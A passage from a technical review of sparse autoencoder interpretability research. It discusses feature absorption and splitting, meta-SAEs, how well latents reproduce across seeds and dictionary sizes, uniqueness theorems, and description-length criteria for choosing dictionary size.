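On an input that contains only the parent, the parent latent fires at strength 1 and the reconstruction is exact. On an input that contains both, the parent latent fires at 1 − δ and the child latent at 1, which gives

$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{p} + (\mathbf{c} + \delta\,\mathbf{p}) = \mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$$

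This is exact for every δ, but the total activation is 2 − δ. The penalty is therefore lowest at δ = 1, where the parent latent is inactive whenever the child is present and the child latent supplies both directions.

The calculation leaves out the increase in the length of the child latent's direction. Templeton and colleagues' penalty includes that length, so for an input with both features it would fall from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1. Full absorption would still give the lowest penalty.

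A proof like this compares a few possible solutions and doesn't show which one training will find. Shi and colleagues likewise note that theoretical results on SAE failures don't establish that every trained dictionary will have them. Chanin and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only with another (the parent), the SAE learned the absorbed solution, in which the parent latent doesn't fire when the child is present. If the parent's strength varied from input to input, the parent latent usually still fired alongside the child, but weakly, at 0.22 instead of 1 in one example. Absorption also appeared in a TopK-style SAE with no sparsity penalty, because merging the two directions frees one of the limited number of active latents for something else.

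Chanin and colleagues studied a language model with a first-letter task, in which the right answer is known for every word. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activations at the new word. For each letter, they used 80% of the words to train a linear probe, a simple classifier based on a single direction in the activations. On the remaining words, they compared the probes with the latents of Google DeepMind's public SAEs, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

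In one of the smaller SAEs, the "starts with S" latent had an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines how often a classifier is right when it fires with how many of the true cases it identifies, and 1 is perfect.) This latent did not fire on "short", but a latent for variants of that word did. The "short" latent's similarity to the "starts with S" probe was 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

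Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model used that contribution. Switching off the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for the answer S, and no other latent had a comparable effect. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, switching off the latent no longer had a significant effect. The latent for the word therefore contained the information about the first letter.

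To measure how common this is, they followed these steps for each letter:

1. Find the latent that tracks the letter. If a second latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, treat the two as an ordinary split and include both. (One SAE had separate latents for capital and lowercase L.)
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all these latents are silent.
3. Count a word as absorbed if one other latent has a similarity above 0.025 with the probe and affects the model's answer by at least 1.0 more than any other latent.
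4. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classified correctly.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some they had trained on Alibaba's Qwen2 0.5B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. They chose their thresholds by looking at examples, but report that a wide range of values works about equally well. Their count is probably too low, because it leaves out words on which the main latent fires weakly or several latents together represent the letter. It also stops at layer 17 of Gemma, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to the position where it will answer.

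Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, argues that absorption is a form of splitting. He shows that in any dictionary with the lowest possible loss, no latent can fire only when another latent is also firing. Such a dictionary can't have both "dog" and "labrador", for example, if "labrador" never fires without "dog". It can have a latent for each breed, which is splitting, or a "labrador" latent and a "dog" latent that fires on all other dogs, which is absorption. In both cases, the latents become mutually exclusive categories.

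Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small. Among 3,700 latents, he found no pair that violated it on the kind of text used in training, but some pairs did on French, German and computer code. The agreement on training-like text is reassuring because his theory ignores the encoder's limitations. It also means that an SAE without an intact "dog" latent isn't evidence that the network lacks a general representation of dogs, since the SAE would break one up.

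### Are the finest latents the real features?

If Bricken and colleagues are right that an unlimited dictionary would return a network's "true features", the finest latents come closest to them. These features would lie in tight clusters, and a smaller dictionary would summarise each cluster with a few broader latents. Finding the correct number of latents would then matter less than it seems, because dictionaries of every size would describe the same features in more or less detail.

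The other interpretation is that many of the finest latents are composites. The network might represent "the current word is *the*" and "this text is about abstract algebra" separately, and the SAE might create a latent for the combination only because its training favors activating one latent over two. In that case, a larger dictionary would contain fewer of the network's own units, at least for common features.

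The evidence from predictions doesn't settle the matter. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model, in which each latent's direction feeds almost directly into the scores for the next word. A composite of "the" and "abstract algebra" would therefore raise the scores of words that suit both, just as the split latent does. The latent for base64-encoded ASCII is better evidence for their conjecture. Letters in base64 could be a combination of "letters" and "base64", but no pair of general features would as obviously combine to represent base64 that decodes to readable text.

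In the first-letter experiments, however, sparser SAEs divided a letter among more latents. All these SAEs described the same language model, so at least some of the splitting came from the analyst's settings.

Gao and colleagues had noted that an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct every activation vector with one latent. Dorrell shows that the training loss favours this outcome, because a single latent pointing straight at a vector needs less total activation than two that add up to it. (Vectors on the same ray from a central point can share a latent.) A real SAE with a simple encoder may never reach this ideal solution, but the result means there is no reason to expect splitting to stop at the true features just because the dictionary is large enough to hold them.

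Splitting can stop for other reasons. When Dorrell gave an SAE 30 latents to describe points arranged in a cross, it used only four, one for each arm. He also shows that an additional latent can't help once the remaining error on every vector is below a limit set by the sparsity coefficient. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports a similar levelling off in a network with 64 hidden neurons that had learned three small logic tasks. The dictionaries ranged from 32 to 1,024 latents. With a sparsity coefficient of at least 0.1, the measured number of features stopped growing as the dictionary grew. At 0.01 it kept growing, and at 10 the features disappeared.

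The paper concludes that, with an appropriate coefficient, the count reflects the network's own structure. That may be right for a task with only 12 relevant input bits. For a language model, nobody knows the correct answer in advance, so an analyst couldn't tell whether a plateau came from the network or from a coefficient high enough to suppress further detail. A weak penalty produced more splitting here, even though sparser SAEs split letters more often. These results can both be true because a stronger penalty increases the benefit of replacing two active latents with one but reduces the benefit of describing small differences.

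Each of the two interpretations could be right about different latents. Bussmann and Leask found a weekday latent in their 768-latent SAE and latents for the individual days in their 49,152-latent one. The weekday direction was close to the average of the directions for the individual days. It seems natural here to call the days the features and the weekday latent a summary of them, but it is harder to call an individual person a feature in the same way.

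### Taking a latent apart

If a latent is a composite, it should be possible to recover its parts. Leask and colleagues tried to do this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE's latents instead of on a network's activations. They trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 "meta-latents" on the 49,152 latent directions of one of their GPT-2 SAEs. About four meta-latents were active for each direction.

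The best-known example is a latent for Albert Einstein. Its meta-latents stand for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for rugby breaks down into sports, words that start with R, references to Ireland and a few others. A latent for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

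To test whether such decompositions make sense in general, Leask and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o-mini write a description of each latent and meta-latent. They showed it the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents the meta-latents belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

This test is easy because the four wrong answers were random latents. Someone who knows only that the answer has something to do with science can pick out Einstein from a list that also contains, say, a comma and a type of furniture. Wrong answers on closely related subjects, such as other physicists, would have shown much better whether the meta-latents specify the latent they make up. The descriptions also weren't fully independent of the answers, since GPT-4o-mini described each meta-latent by looking at the latents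 that used it, which could include the one it later had to identify.

The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the latents' directions, far more than chance. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions, and the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of the variance in another random direction. But almost half of the variance in the latents' directions remains unexplained, and it could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German-speaking scientists. The result therefore shows that the latents share parts, but not that they consist entirely of shared parts.

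Leask and colleagues have stronger evidence that these parts are more than a product of the second training run. Many meta-latents pointed in nearly the same directions as latents in an ordinary SAE of similar size trained on GPT-2's activations. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with its closest match from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse. So combining latents from a small dictionary can approximate the latents in a large one.

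This supports the composite interpretation, but Bricken and colleagues' conjecture can explain part of it. If the true features lie in tight clusters, the members of a cluster share a direction, and both a small SAE and a meta-SAE would find it. The Einstein example is harder to explain this way because its parts come from several unrelated groups, and a cluster of scientists would account for the science but not for the capital E.

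Even a perfect decomposition wouldn't show that the network uses the parts. A vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, and the network might respond to Einstein's direction as a whole. Testing this requires changing a single part, for instance by removing the German component and checking whether the model still gets Einstein's birthplace right. Chanin and colleagues did essentially this for one latent when they removed the "starts with S" component from "short", and found that the model did use that component. The meta-SAE experiments don't include such an intervention.

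Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features. They acknowledge studying only two language models and no very large SAEs. For the sizes they studied, the conclusion seems right even with a different threshold or a stricter matching test. A small dictionary clearly misses some features, and many latents in a large one overlap too much to be independent building blocks. It is less certain that the parts Leask and colleagues found are any closer to the network's own units.

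Training can make latents less divisible. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained a small meta-SAE alongside the main SAE on GPT-2 Large, and penalised the main SAE whenever the meta-SAE could easily reconstruct its directions. Latents that fired on words with several meanings then split into one latent per meaning. The reconstructions were slightly worse, and substituting them for the activations raised the language model's loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for an SAE trained without the penalty. In these cases the more atomic latents were also narrower, so splitting can remove a mixture as well as create one.

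### Measuring one latent at a time

Many studies score each latent separately and count how many pass a threshold. Such counts can change with the dictionary even when the network stays the same.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) ran into this problem when measuring which latents contribute to attention, the mechanism by which a language model moves information between words. The paper's test multiplies a latent's direction by the network's weights and checks how strongly the result would affect an attention score. A smaller share of latents passed this test in Llama 3.1 8B, with a dictionary of 32,768 latents, than in Gemma 2 9B, with 16,384.

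Part of the difference may arise because the percentages are calculated from dictionaries of different sizes. If both dictionaries contained 1,000 latents with a given role, they would make up 6.1% of the smaller dictionary and 3.1% of the larger.

Splitting can also lower the scores. Suppose one latent carries a concept and scores 6, where 4 is enough to pass. If a larger dictionary splits the concept equally between two latents, each scores 3 and neither passes. The number of passing latents drops from one to zero, although the network still computes the same thing. The paper offers this as a possible explanation but doesn't test it, and the two language models differ in many other ways. Adding up the scores of related latents would solve the problem, but the analyst would first have to decide which latents are related, which requires another threshold.

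The same difficulty affects attempts to control a model. Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma give the wrong first letter by switching off the latent for the correct letter and switching on the latent for another. This worked better with the 16,000-latent SAEs than with the 65,000-latent ones. Larger dictionaries aren't worse at everything, though. When Leask and colleagues classified text using the single best latent, accuracy rose with dictionary size on some datasets and fell on others.

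## Do the same features return with another size, seed or dataset?

Many features return, but the share that does usually falls as the dictionary grows. In one recent study, two SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights had about 30% of their latents in common. In another, about 70% of the latents in a medium-sized SAE had close matches in every larger one. The second study also includes a proof that, under certain conditions, sparse data have only one correct dictionary.

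### Changing only the random seed

SAE training starts from random weights, which the computer generates from a number called the seed. An analyst has no reason to prefer one seed to another, so would hope to get the same latents from all of them. Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed.

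Two SAEs can contain the same latents in a different order, so Paulo and Belrose first paired them up using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the latents' decoder directions and once on their encoder weights. They counted a pair as shared only if both runs matched it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

On one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, shared 42% of them. On a layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 latents. Training more SAEs reduced the number of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, an average of about 35% of each one's latents still had no counterpart in the other eight.

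The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose made the dictionary larger or let more latents fire at once, and rose when they trained the SAEs for longer. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty overlapped more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

This helps explain why Leask and colleagues had found much better agreement. Shi and colleagues report that 94% of the latents in one of Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs had a match in a second SAE trained with another seed. Those SAEs had only 3,072 latents and used ReLU, not TopK. Leask and colleagues also compared only decoder directions and didn't require a one-to-one pairing. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the looser and stricter counts separately, which makes such comparisons easier.

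High agreement can also come from shared starting weights. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Another group had successfully matched latents between neighbouring layers using this collection, and Paulo and Belrose think the shared seed probably helped. Shi and colleagues describe a type of SAE that seemed unusually stable because every run began from the same directions, but it lost this advantage when the runs had independent starting points.

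Paulo and Belrose attribute the seed dependence to the shape of the loss. Training lowers the loss in small steps until no small step helps, and it can stop at many different solutions. They had still expected the dictionaries to overlap more. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a universal list of the network's features.

At least one of the unmatched latents was easy to interpret. It fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could tell with 86.5% accuracy which passages activated it. Its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10, so a single training run can miss such features. On average, though, latents that appeared in more of the SAEs had more accurate descriptions.

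Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that latents recurring across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable latents have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text, but as a group they lie in low-dimensional subspaces that also recur across seeds.

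Two SAEs can recover the same subspace with different latents. Suppose one SAE describes a three-dimensional space with three perpendicular directions. In the coordinates they define, a second SAE could use the directions (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 2/3, −1/3). These are also perpendicular and cover the same space, but none has a similarity above 0.67 with any of the original three, so no latents would match at a threshold of 0.7.

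Some of the seed dependence comes from how SAEs compute their activations. A standard encoder uses one quick formula for every input, which generally doesn't give the best activations for the current dictionary. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes a method that searches for good sparse activations for each input before each dictionary update. With this method, runs with different seeds agreed substantially more, on both vision and language models. Part of the disagreement that Paulo and Belrose measured may therefore be avoidable.

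### When is only one dictionary possible?

Seed dependence could mean that the network has no definite set of features, or that it has one but training often fails to find it. Mathematicians have studied the related question of whether a different set of features could produce the same data when the data really are sums of a few features.

Suppose every input has exactly two active features, and their strengths vary independently. The inputs with "dog" and "red" then fill part of a plane. A second dictionary that also uses two latents per input has finitely many pairs of latents, each covering one plane, so one of those planes must be the dog-and-red plane. Another must be the dog-and-blue plane. These two planes meet only along the direction of "dog", so the second dictionary must have a latent along that direction, as long as no small group of its latents is redundant.

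Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer (2015), among others, proved uniqueness theorems of this kind. The theorems assume that the rival dictionary has the same number of latents and the same number active at once. An analyst knows neither number in advance, so Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compared dictionaries of different sizes and sparsities. They assume that a network's activation vectors are sums of M feature directions, with at most K active at a time, and that no combination of up to 2K directions nearly cancels out. They also assume that every set of K features occurs together with enough variation in strength.

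Their first theorem is that, under these assumptions, no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer than K active latents. A dictionary with fewer than M latents must use at least 2K of them on some inputs. For almost any choice of directions, a smaller dictionary needs far more than 2K. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary that is 10% too small would need more than 300 active latents.

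In Leask and colleagues' coloured-shapes example, a dictionary can represent a blue square with one active "blue square" latent, although the network has separate features for blue and square. This works because each feature is either present or absent. If their strengths varied separately, a "blue square" latent would be exact for only one ratio between them, and no finite number of such latents, used one at a time, could cover every ratio.

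The theorem's assumption is strong, however, because requiring every set of K features to occur together rules out features that exclude one another, such as "square" and "circle". Language has many such features. For example, the current word can't be both "the" and "dog".

The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers dictionaries too small to hold every feature. Under this theorem, an SAE with m latents learns every feature that is common enough compared with the combined frequency of all the features outside the m most common. This is because an SAE that missed or garbled a common feature would make a larger error than one that left out all the rare ones.

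The theorem requires exactly K features to be active on every input, and the SAE must also be limited to K. The features' strengths must vary smoothly, and no feature may almost always be active when another is. The SAE's error must be within a constant factor of the lowest possible error.

The number of features that the theorem guarantees depends on how quickly their frequencies fall. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², all the features after the m-th have a combined frequency of about 1/m. Feature i therefore qualifies if

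$$\frac{1}{i^2} \geq \frac{C}{m}, \quad\text{or}\quad i \leq \sqrt{m/C}$$

where C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. For 4,096 latents, the guarantee is of the order of 64 features. More generally, if frequencies fall as $1/i^{\alpha}$ with α above 1, the guarantee is of order $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. At α = 1.2 that is only about 4 out of 4,096. Under Zipf's law, which Templeton and colleagues thought might apply to features, α is 1 and the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

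The third theorem extends the recovery principle to hierarchies in which each parent feature has two children, exactly one of which is active whenever the parent is. A large enough SAE then has a latent that fires on nearly the same inputs as the parent, and one for each child, at least for the more common families. Broad latents that disappear as a dictionary grows should therefore return when it grows further.

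### Testing the theory on two embedding models

The theorems don't show that real networks have such features, so Peng and colleagues tested three predictions. Many latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both datasets. And a large enough SAE should contain both broad and narrow latents from the same hierarchy.

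An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Peng and colleagues used two such models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on the vectors for about 90 million texts. They raised the number of active latents from 32 in the smallest SAE to 128 in the largest.

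A latent counted as persistent if its direction had a match of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. Among the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of latents were persistent for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron. For Gemini, Peng and colleagues also repeated three sizes with another seed:

| Latents | Matched in an SAE of the same size with another seed | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
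| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

At 32,768 latents, changing the size leaves only slightly more latents without a match than changing the seed does. But the test in the last column is stricter for smaller SAEs, because a latent in the smallest SAE must have a match in eight larger ones, while a latent in the SAE with 32,768 must have a match in only two.

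To test the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five text collections, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 26% and 59% of the latents had matches in an SAE trained on another collection. For comparison, they used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of these directions matched, and the median was 1%. Similarity between the collections therefore doesn't fully explain why so many latents matched.

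Principal components are a fairly weak baseline, though, because a small change in the data can rotate two of them if the data vary about equally along both. SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds would be a more informative comparison for the 26–59%. Peng and colleagues didn't make this comparison at 16,384 latents, but their results for Gemini at the sizes on either side suggest a figure between 54.5% and 87.0%. Fewer latents therefore probably recur when the data change than when only the seed does.

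For the third prediction, they used categories with a known hierarchy: the first one or two letters of a word, the country and continent of a city, and the biological classification of a species. They looked for the single latent that best identified each category. At every level of each hierarchy, the average F1 score was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

Words beginning with "a" show a broad latent vanishing and returning. The table gives the share of words on which the most general "a" latent in three of the Gemini SAEs fires:

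| Latents | Words in "ab" | Words in "ah" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

At a dictionary size of 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" cover most of the words that the general latent misses. The largest SAE also has those narrow latents, but its general latent is almost complete.

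Peng and colleagues explain this pattern with texts about cats and dogs, both of which also have the broader feature "pet". The result depends on how many latents the SAE can spare for this family:

- With one latent, its direction is mostly "pet" with some "cat" and some "dog". It fires on all the texts, but reconstructs each animal as half cat and half dog.
- With two latents, one stands for "pet" plus "cat" and the other for "pet" plus "dog". The reconstruction is exact, but no latent fires on all pets.
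- With three latents, "pet", "cat" and "dog" each have their own, and "pet" again fires on everything.

In this example, the third latent doesn't improve the reconstruction, which is already exact with two. It helps only if the strengths vary separately. Suppose a text has "pet" at strength 1 and "cat" at 0.5, and that the two directions are perpendicular. A single latent halfway between them gives each a strength of 0.75 at best, which leaves a squared error of 0.125. Separate latents leave no error, but two must be active instead of one.

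The SAE therefore needs to be allowed another active latent as well as a larger dictionary. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 active latents in the smaller SAEs too, the dip at middle sizes disappeared. They conclude that feature splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents, which fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument that many SAEs are too sparse.

They also ran k-means on the same vectors, with 512 to 131,072 clusters. As the number of clusters grew, they all became smaller. Larger SAEs instead kept about as many broad latents as smaller ones and added a long tail of narrow ones. The largest Gemini SAE, for example, has latents for music, jazz and John Coltrane, which no partition could contain together because these categories overlap.

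Peng and colleagues acknowledge that part of this contrast is arithmetic. Each text belongs to exactly one cluster, so when the number of clusters rises from 4,096 to 131,072, the average cluster must shrink from about 22,000 texts to 685. The average latent also fires on a smaller share of texts, at most 0.78% at the smaller size and 0.10% at the larger, but the drop is less steep because more latents are active in the larger SAEs. Still, averages don't determine how many broad units remain, so the comparison gives the theory some support.

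### How far do the two studies disagree?

The two studies disagree less than the figures of 30% and 70% suggest. With 32,768 latents, Peng and colleagues found 54.5% agreement between seeds, and Paulo and Belrose found 42% for Pythia. Some of the remaining gap may come from the matching rule, since Peng and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

Both studies also found that the overlap between seeds falls as dictionaries grow. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs diverge with scale, whereas Peng and colleagues describe larger SAEs as recovering more of the same features. The seed test supports both descriptions, because from 512 to 32,768 latents, the share with a match fell from 92% to 54% while the number of matched latents rose 38-fold.

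The difference between the networks may matter more. Paulo and Belrose studied activations inside language models, where each token has its own vector. Peng and colleagues studied finished vectors that each summarize a whole text. They name the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output, as a natural next test. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet were trained on the residual stream, so the 70% figure may not carry over to them.

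The studies also differ on which latents return. Under the recovery principle, latents for common features should. In Peng and colleagues' SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, the most frequent latents had counterparts with every seed and the rarest had none. But many unmatched latents fired more often than the average matched one, which the principle doesn't predict. This may be because the wrong sparsity had turned some frequent latents into mixtures.

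Both studies use a similarity threshold of 0.7. Chance matches are very unlikely, because two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, but mixtures can still pass the threshold. In the Gemini SAE with 2,048 latents, the "ab" latent combines 0.85 of the largest SAE's "ab" direction with 0.36 of its "a" direction, yet it would count as a match for the pure "ab" latent.

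A latent can also keep its direction while its behaviour changes. The general "a" latent in the 2,048-latent SAE has almost the same direction as the one in the largest SAE, although it misses most words in "ab", "ap" and "as". When Peng and colleagues compared activations instead of directions, the persistent share at 4,096 latents fell from 72.6% to 59.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 66.4% for Nemotron.

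The recovery principle also guarantees far fewer features than the experiments found. Even if feature frequencies fall as fast as 1/i², it guarantees on the order of 64 out of 4,096, whereas 2,974 Gemini latents persisted. The bound may be too conservative, since SAEs in simulations with known features recovered many more of them than the theorem guarantees.

But many latents would also persist if activations merely had some strong, common directions that any good dictionary must capture, even if the network had no complete set of indivisible features. The experiments are some evidence for Peng and colleagues' theory, because they could have refuted it and didn't, but they don't rule out this weaker alternative.

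It is also unclear whether the latents in the largest SAE are indivisible. Peng and colleagues use them as stand-ins for the network's true features. They show, for example, that one latent in the SAE with 4,096 latents mixes the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers, each of which has its own latent in the largest SAE. Conversely, Leask and colleagues broke down a large dictionary's Einstein latent into directions much like those of a smaller dictionary. Since directions can be decomposed either way, these decompositions can't show which dictionary is closer to the network's own units.

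### Must the best dictionary split hierarchies?

According to Dorrell, the best possible dictionary never has intact latents for both "dog" and "labrador", but Peng and colleagues state in their third theorem that a large enough SAE recovers both. The two results seem to contradict each other because the theories measure sparsity differently.

Chanin and colleagues' absorption calculation also works when the strengths vary. If the parent feature has strength a and the child has strength b, then for any number t,

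$$a\,\mathbf{p} + b\,\mathbf{c} = (a + t\,b)\,\mathbf{p} + b\,(\mathbf{c} - t\,\mathbf{p})$$

The reconstruction is the same for every t. A negative t moves some of the parent's direction into the child latent. Full absorption occurs when a = b and t = −1.

The objective for Dorrell's dictionaries penalizes total activation. Making t slightly negative lowers that penalty, as absorption did in the earlier calculation, so the dictionary with both latents intact can't be the best one.

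Peng and colleagues limit only the number of active latents. Changing t doesn't change that number as long as the parent latent still fires, so weakening the parent latent has no benefit. They also assume that the child can be much stronger than the parent on some inputs. Any negative t would then require the parent latent to have a negative activation on some of those inputs, which an SAE doesn't allow. But if the limit is too low, silencing the parent latent lets another latent fire, which is how Chanin and colleagues explained absorption in a TopK-style SAE.

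So the theorems don't conflict, but they imply different things about SAEs with a sparsity penalty, such as those for Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge close to others for Alcatraz and the Presidio. Peng and colleagues think these latents all contain a shared "San Francisco" direction because the penalty was too high. Dorrell's account implies that lowering the penalty wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the argument about t works for any penalty above zero. Training SAEs with progressively weaker penalties and checking whether the broad latents return would help to settle this.

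The two theories also differ about very large dictionaries. In Dorrell's theory, splitting can continue until every vector has a latent pointing in its direction. Peng and colleagues consider only dictionaries in which no small group of latents nearly cancels out, which excludes almost parallel latents, but SAE training doesn't impose this condition. In an example from Shi and colleagues, with data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, a random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower penalised loss than the best dictionary of two.

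Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with different seeds agreed better when they used a sparsity penalty than when they used TopK. But by Dorrell's argument, the penalty favours splitting hierarchies. It could therefore push every run towards the same artificial split, so a latent that returns with every seed isn't necessarily one of the network's own units.

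## Can a rule replace the analyst's choice?

A rule can choose the number of units, but every rule researchers have tried still requires the analyst to choose something else, such as an error tolerance, a time limit or which outputs count as different. Some of these choices are much easier to justify than a grid size. In automaton extraction, the network's outputs can show where a partition needs more detail. SAE researchers have no equally clear signal, so their rules depend more on what the analyst decides to penalise.

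### The shortest description

Omlin and Giles preferred the smallest consistent automaton, and they could test this simplicity rule on labelled strings they hadn't used in the selection. SAEs have no equivalent labels, because nobody can list a language model's correct features and count how many a dictionary found. A simplicity rule for SAEs therefore needs some other justification.

Bricken and colleagues first looked for the dictionary that minimised the total information in the SAE and the data together. This total generally didn't correspond to how interpretable the latents seemed or how sparse they were. An SAE with hundreds of active latents and a low reconstruction error could have a lower total than a sparser SAE with a higher error.

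Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed a version that holds the error fixed. They use the minimum description length principle, which favours the model that describes the data in the fewest bits. Imagine sending a network's activations to a friend who already has the SAE's decoder. For each token, you send the strength of every active latent and say which latents they are. With B bits per strength and m latents in the dictionary, this takes at most about

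$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 m)$$

bits. An open-source SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, of which about 65 are active, needs 1,405 bits per token at 7 bits per strength. Sending the 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits, although that message is exact and the SAE explains only 93% of the variance.

At the opposite extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, with only one active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate a description length of 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them. The formula gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than for the ordinary SAE.

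To choose an SAE, they follow these steps:

1. Set the largest acceptable error.
2. Train SAEs with different dictionary sizes and sparsities that all meet it.
3. Round the activations as coarsely as possible without exceeding the error.
4. Calculate how many bits each latent's activations take on average, and add these up.
5. Choose the SAE with the smallest total.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments of digits, some little more than points. The wide SAEs with few active latents nearly memorised whole digits. The SAE with the shortest description lay between these extremes, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The description also seemed to start lengthening at about the dictionary size where dead latents became more common, though Ayonrinde and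 colleagues didn't test this systematically.

Holding the reconstruction error constant deals with the problem Bricken and colleagues met, because better reconstruction can no longer offset a long description. But the analyst now has to choose the error level. Ayonrinde and colleagues used a mean squared error of 0.0150 for the digits, and a different value could have led to a different choice of SAE.

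On a language model, the rule may select very large dictionaries. According to Gao and colleagues' formula, a dictionary of 10,000 latents with 128 active per token reconstructs GPT-4's activations about as well as one of 49,000 with 32 active. With 7 bits for each active latent's strength, the smaller dictionary needs about 2,600 bits per token and the larger about 720. If the formula still holds with 16 active latents, a dictionary of about 190,000 would lower this to about 390. Enlarging the dictionary adds few bits per active latent because $\log_2 m$ grows slowly.

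These figures leave out the dictionary, which the friend also has to receive. Ayonrinde and colleagues ignore it because you send it only once, however many tokens follow. For the GPT-2 SAE, the 25,000 directions would take about 134 million bits at the same precision, as many as it takes to describe 96,000 tokens. That is negligible in a message describing a billion tokens, but it would roughly double the length of one describing a book.

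*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) counts the dictionary as part of the description when it applies the principle to vision models. It compares ordinary SAEs with dictionaries whose units are blocks of several directions that switch on together. The list of active blocks usually takes up the largest part of the description. At a chosen level of error, the description was shortest with two to four directions per block, and the best number fell slightly as the dictionary grew. An ordinary SAE has one direction per latent, so analysts can use the rule to assess the form of the units as well as their number.

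### Three colours and three shapes

A simplicity rule has to weigh the number of latents against how many are active at once. In Leask and colleagues' example of three colours and three shapes, a dictionary can have six latents for the individual colours and shapes, with two active per input, or nine for the combinations, with one active. If all combinations are equally common, an ideal code needs log₂ 3 bits for the colour and log₂ 3 for the shape, or log₂ 9 for the combination, which is about 3.2 bits per input either way. With ten colours and ten shapes, again equally common in every combination, the dictionary needs 20 latents or 100, and an ideal code needs about 6.6 bits per input for either.

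The amount of information in each input therefore doesn't favour one dictionary over the other. A rule can separate them only by charging for something else. Suppose it charges *a* for each active latent and *b* for each latent in the dictionary:

| | Cost of parts | Cost of combinations | Parts are cheaper if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 colours, 3 shapes | 2a + 6b | a + 9b | a is less than 3b |
| 10 colours, 10 shapes | 2a + 20b | a + 100b | a is less than 80b |

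The usual SAE loss has no *b*, because the analyst fixes the dictionary size before training. If the dictionary has room for the combinations, including them lowers the loss. Zhang and colleagues give a condition for when one "fruit" latent replaces several narrower ones, but it depends on a penalty for active latents, which the analyst also sets.

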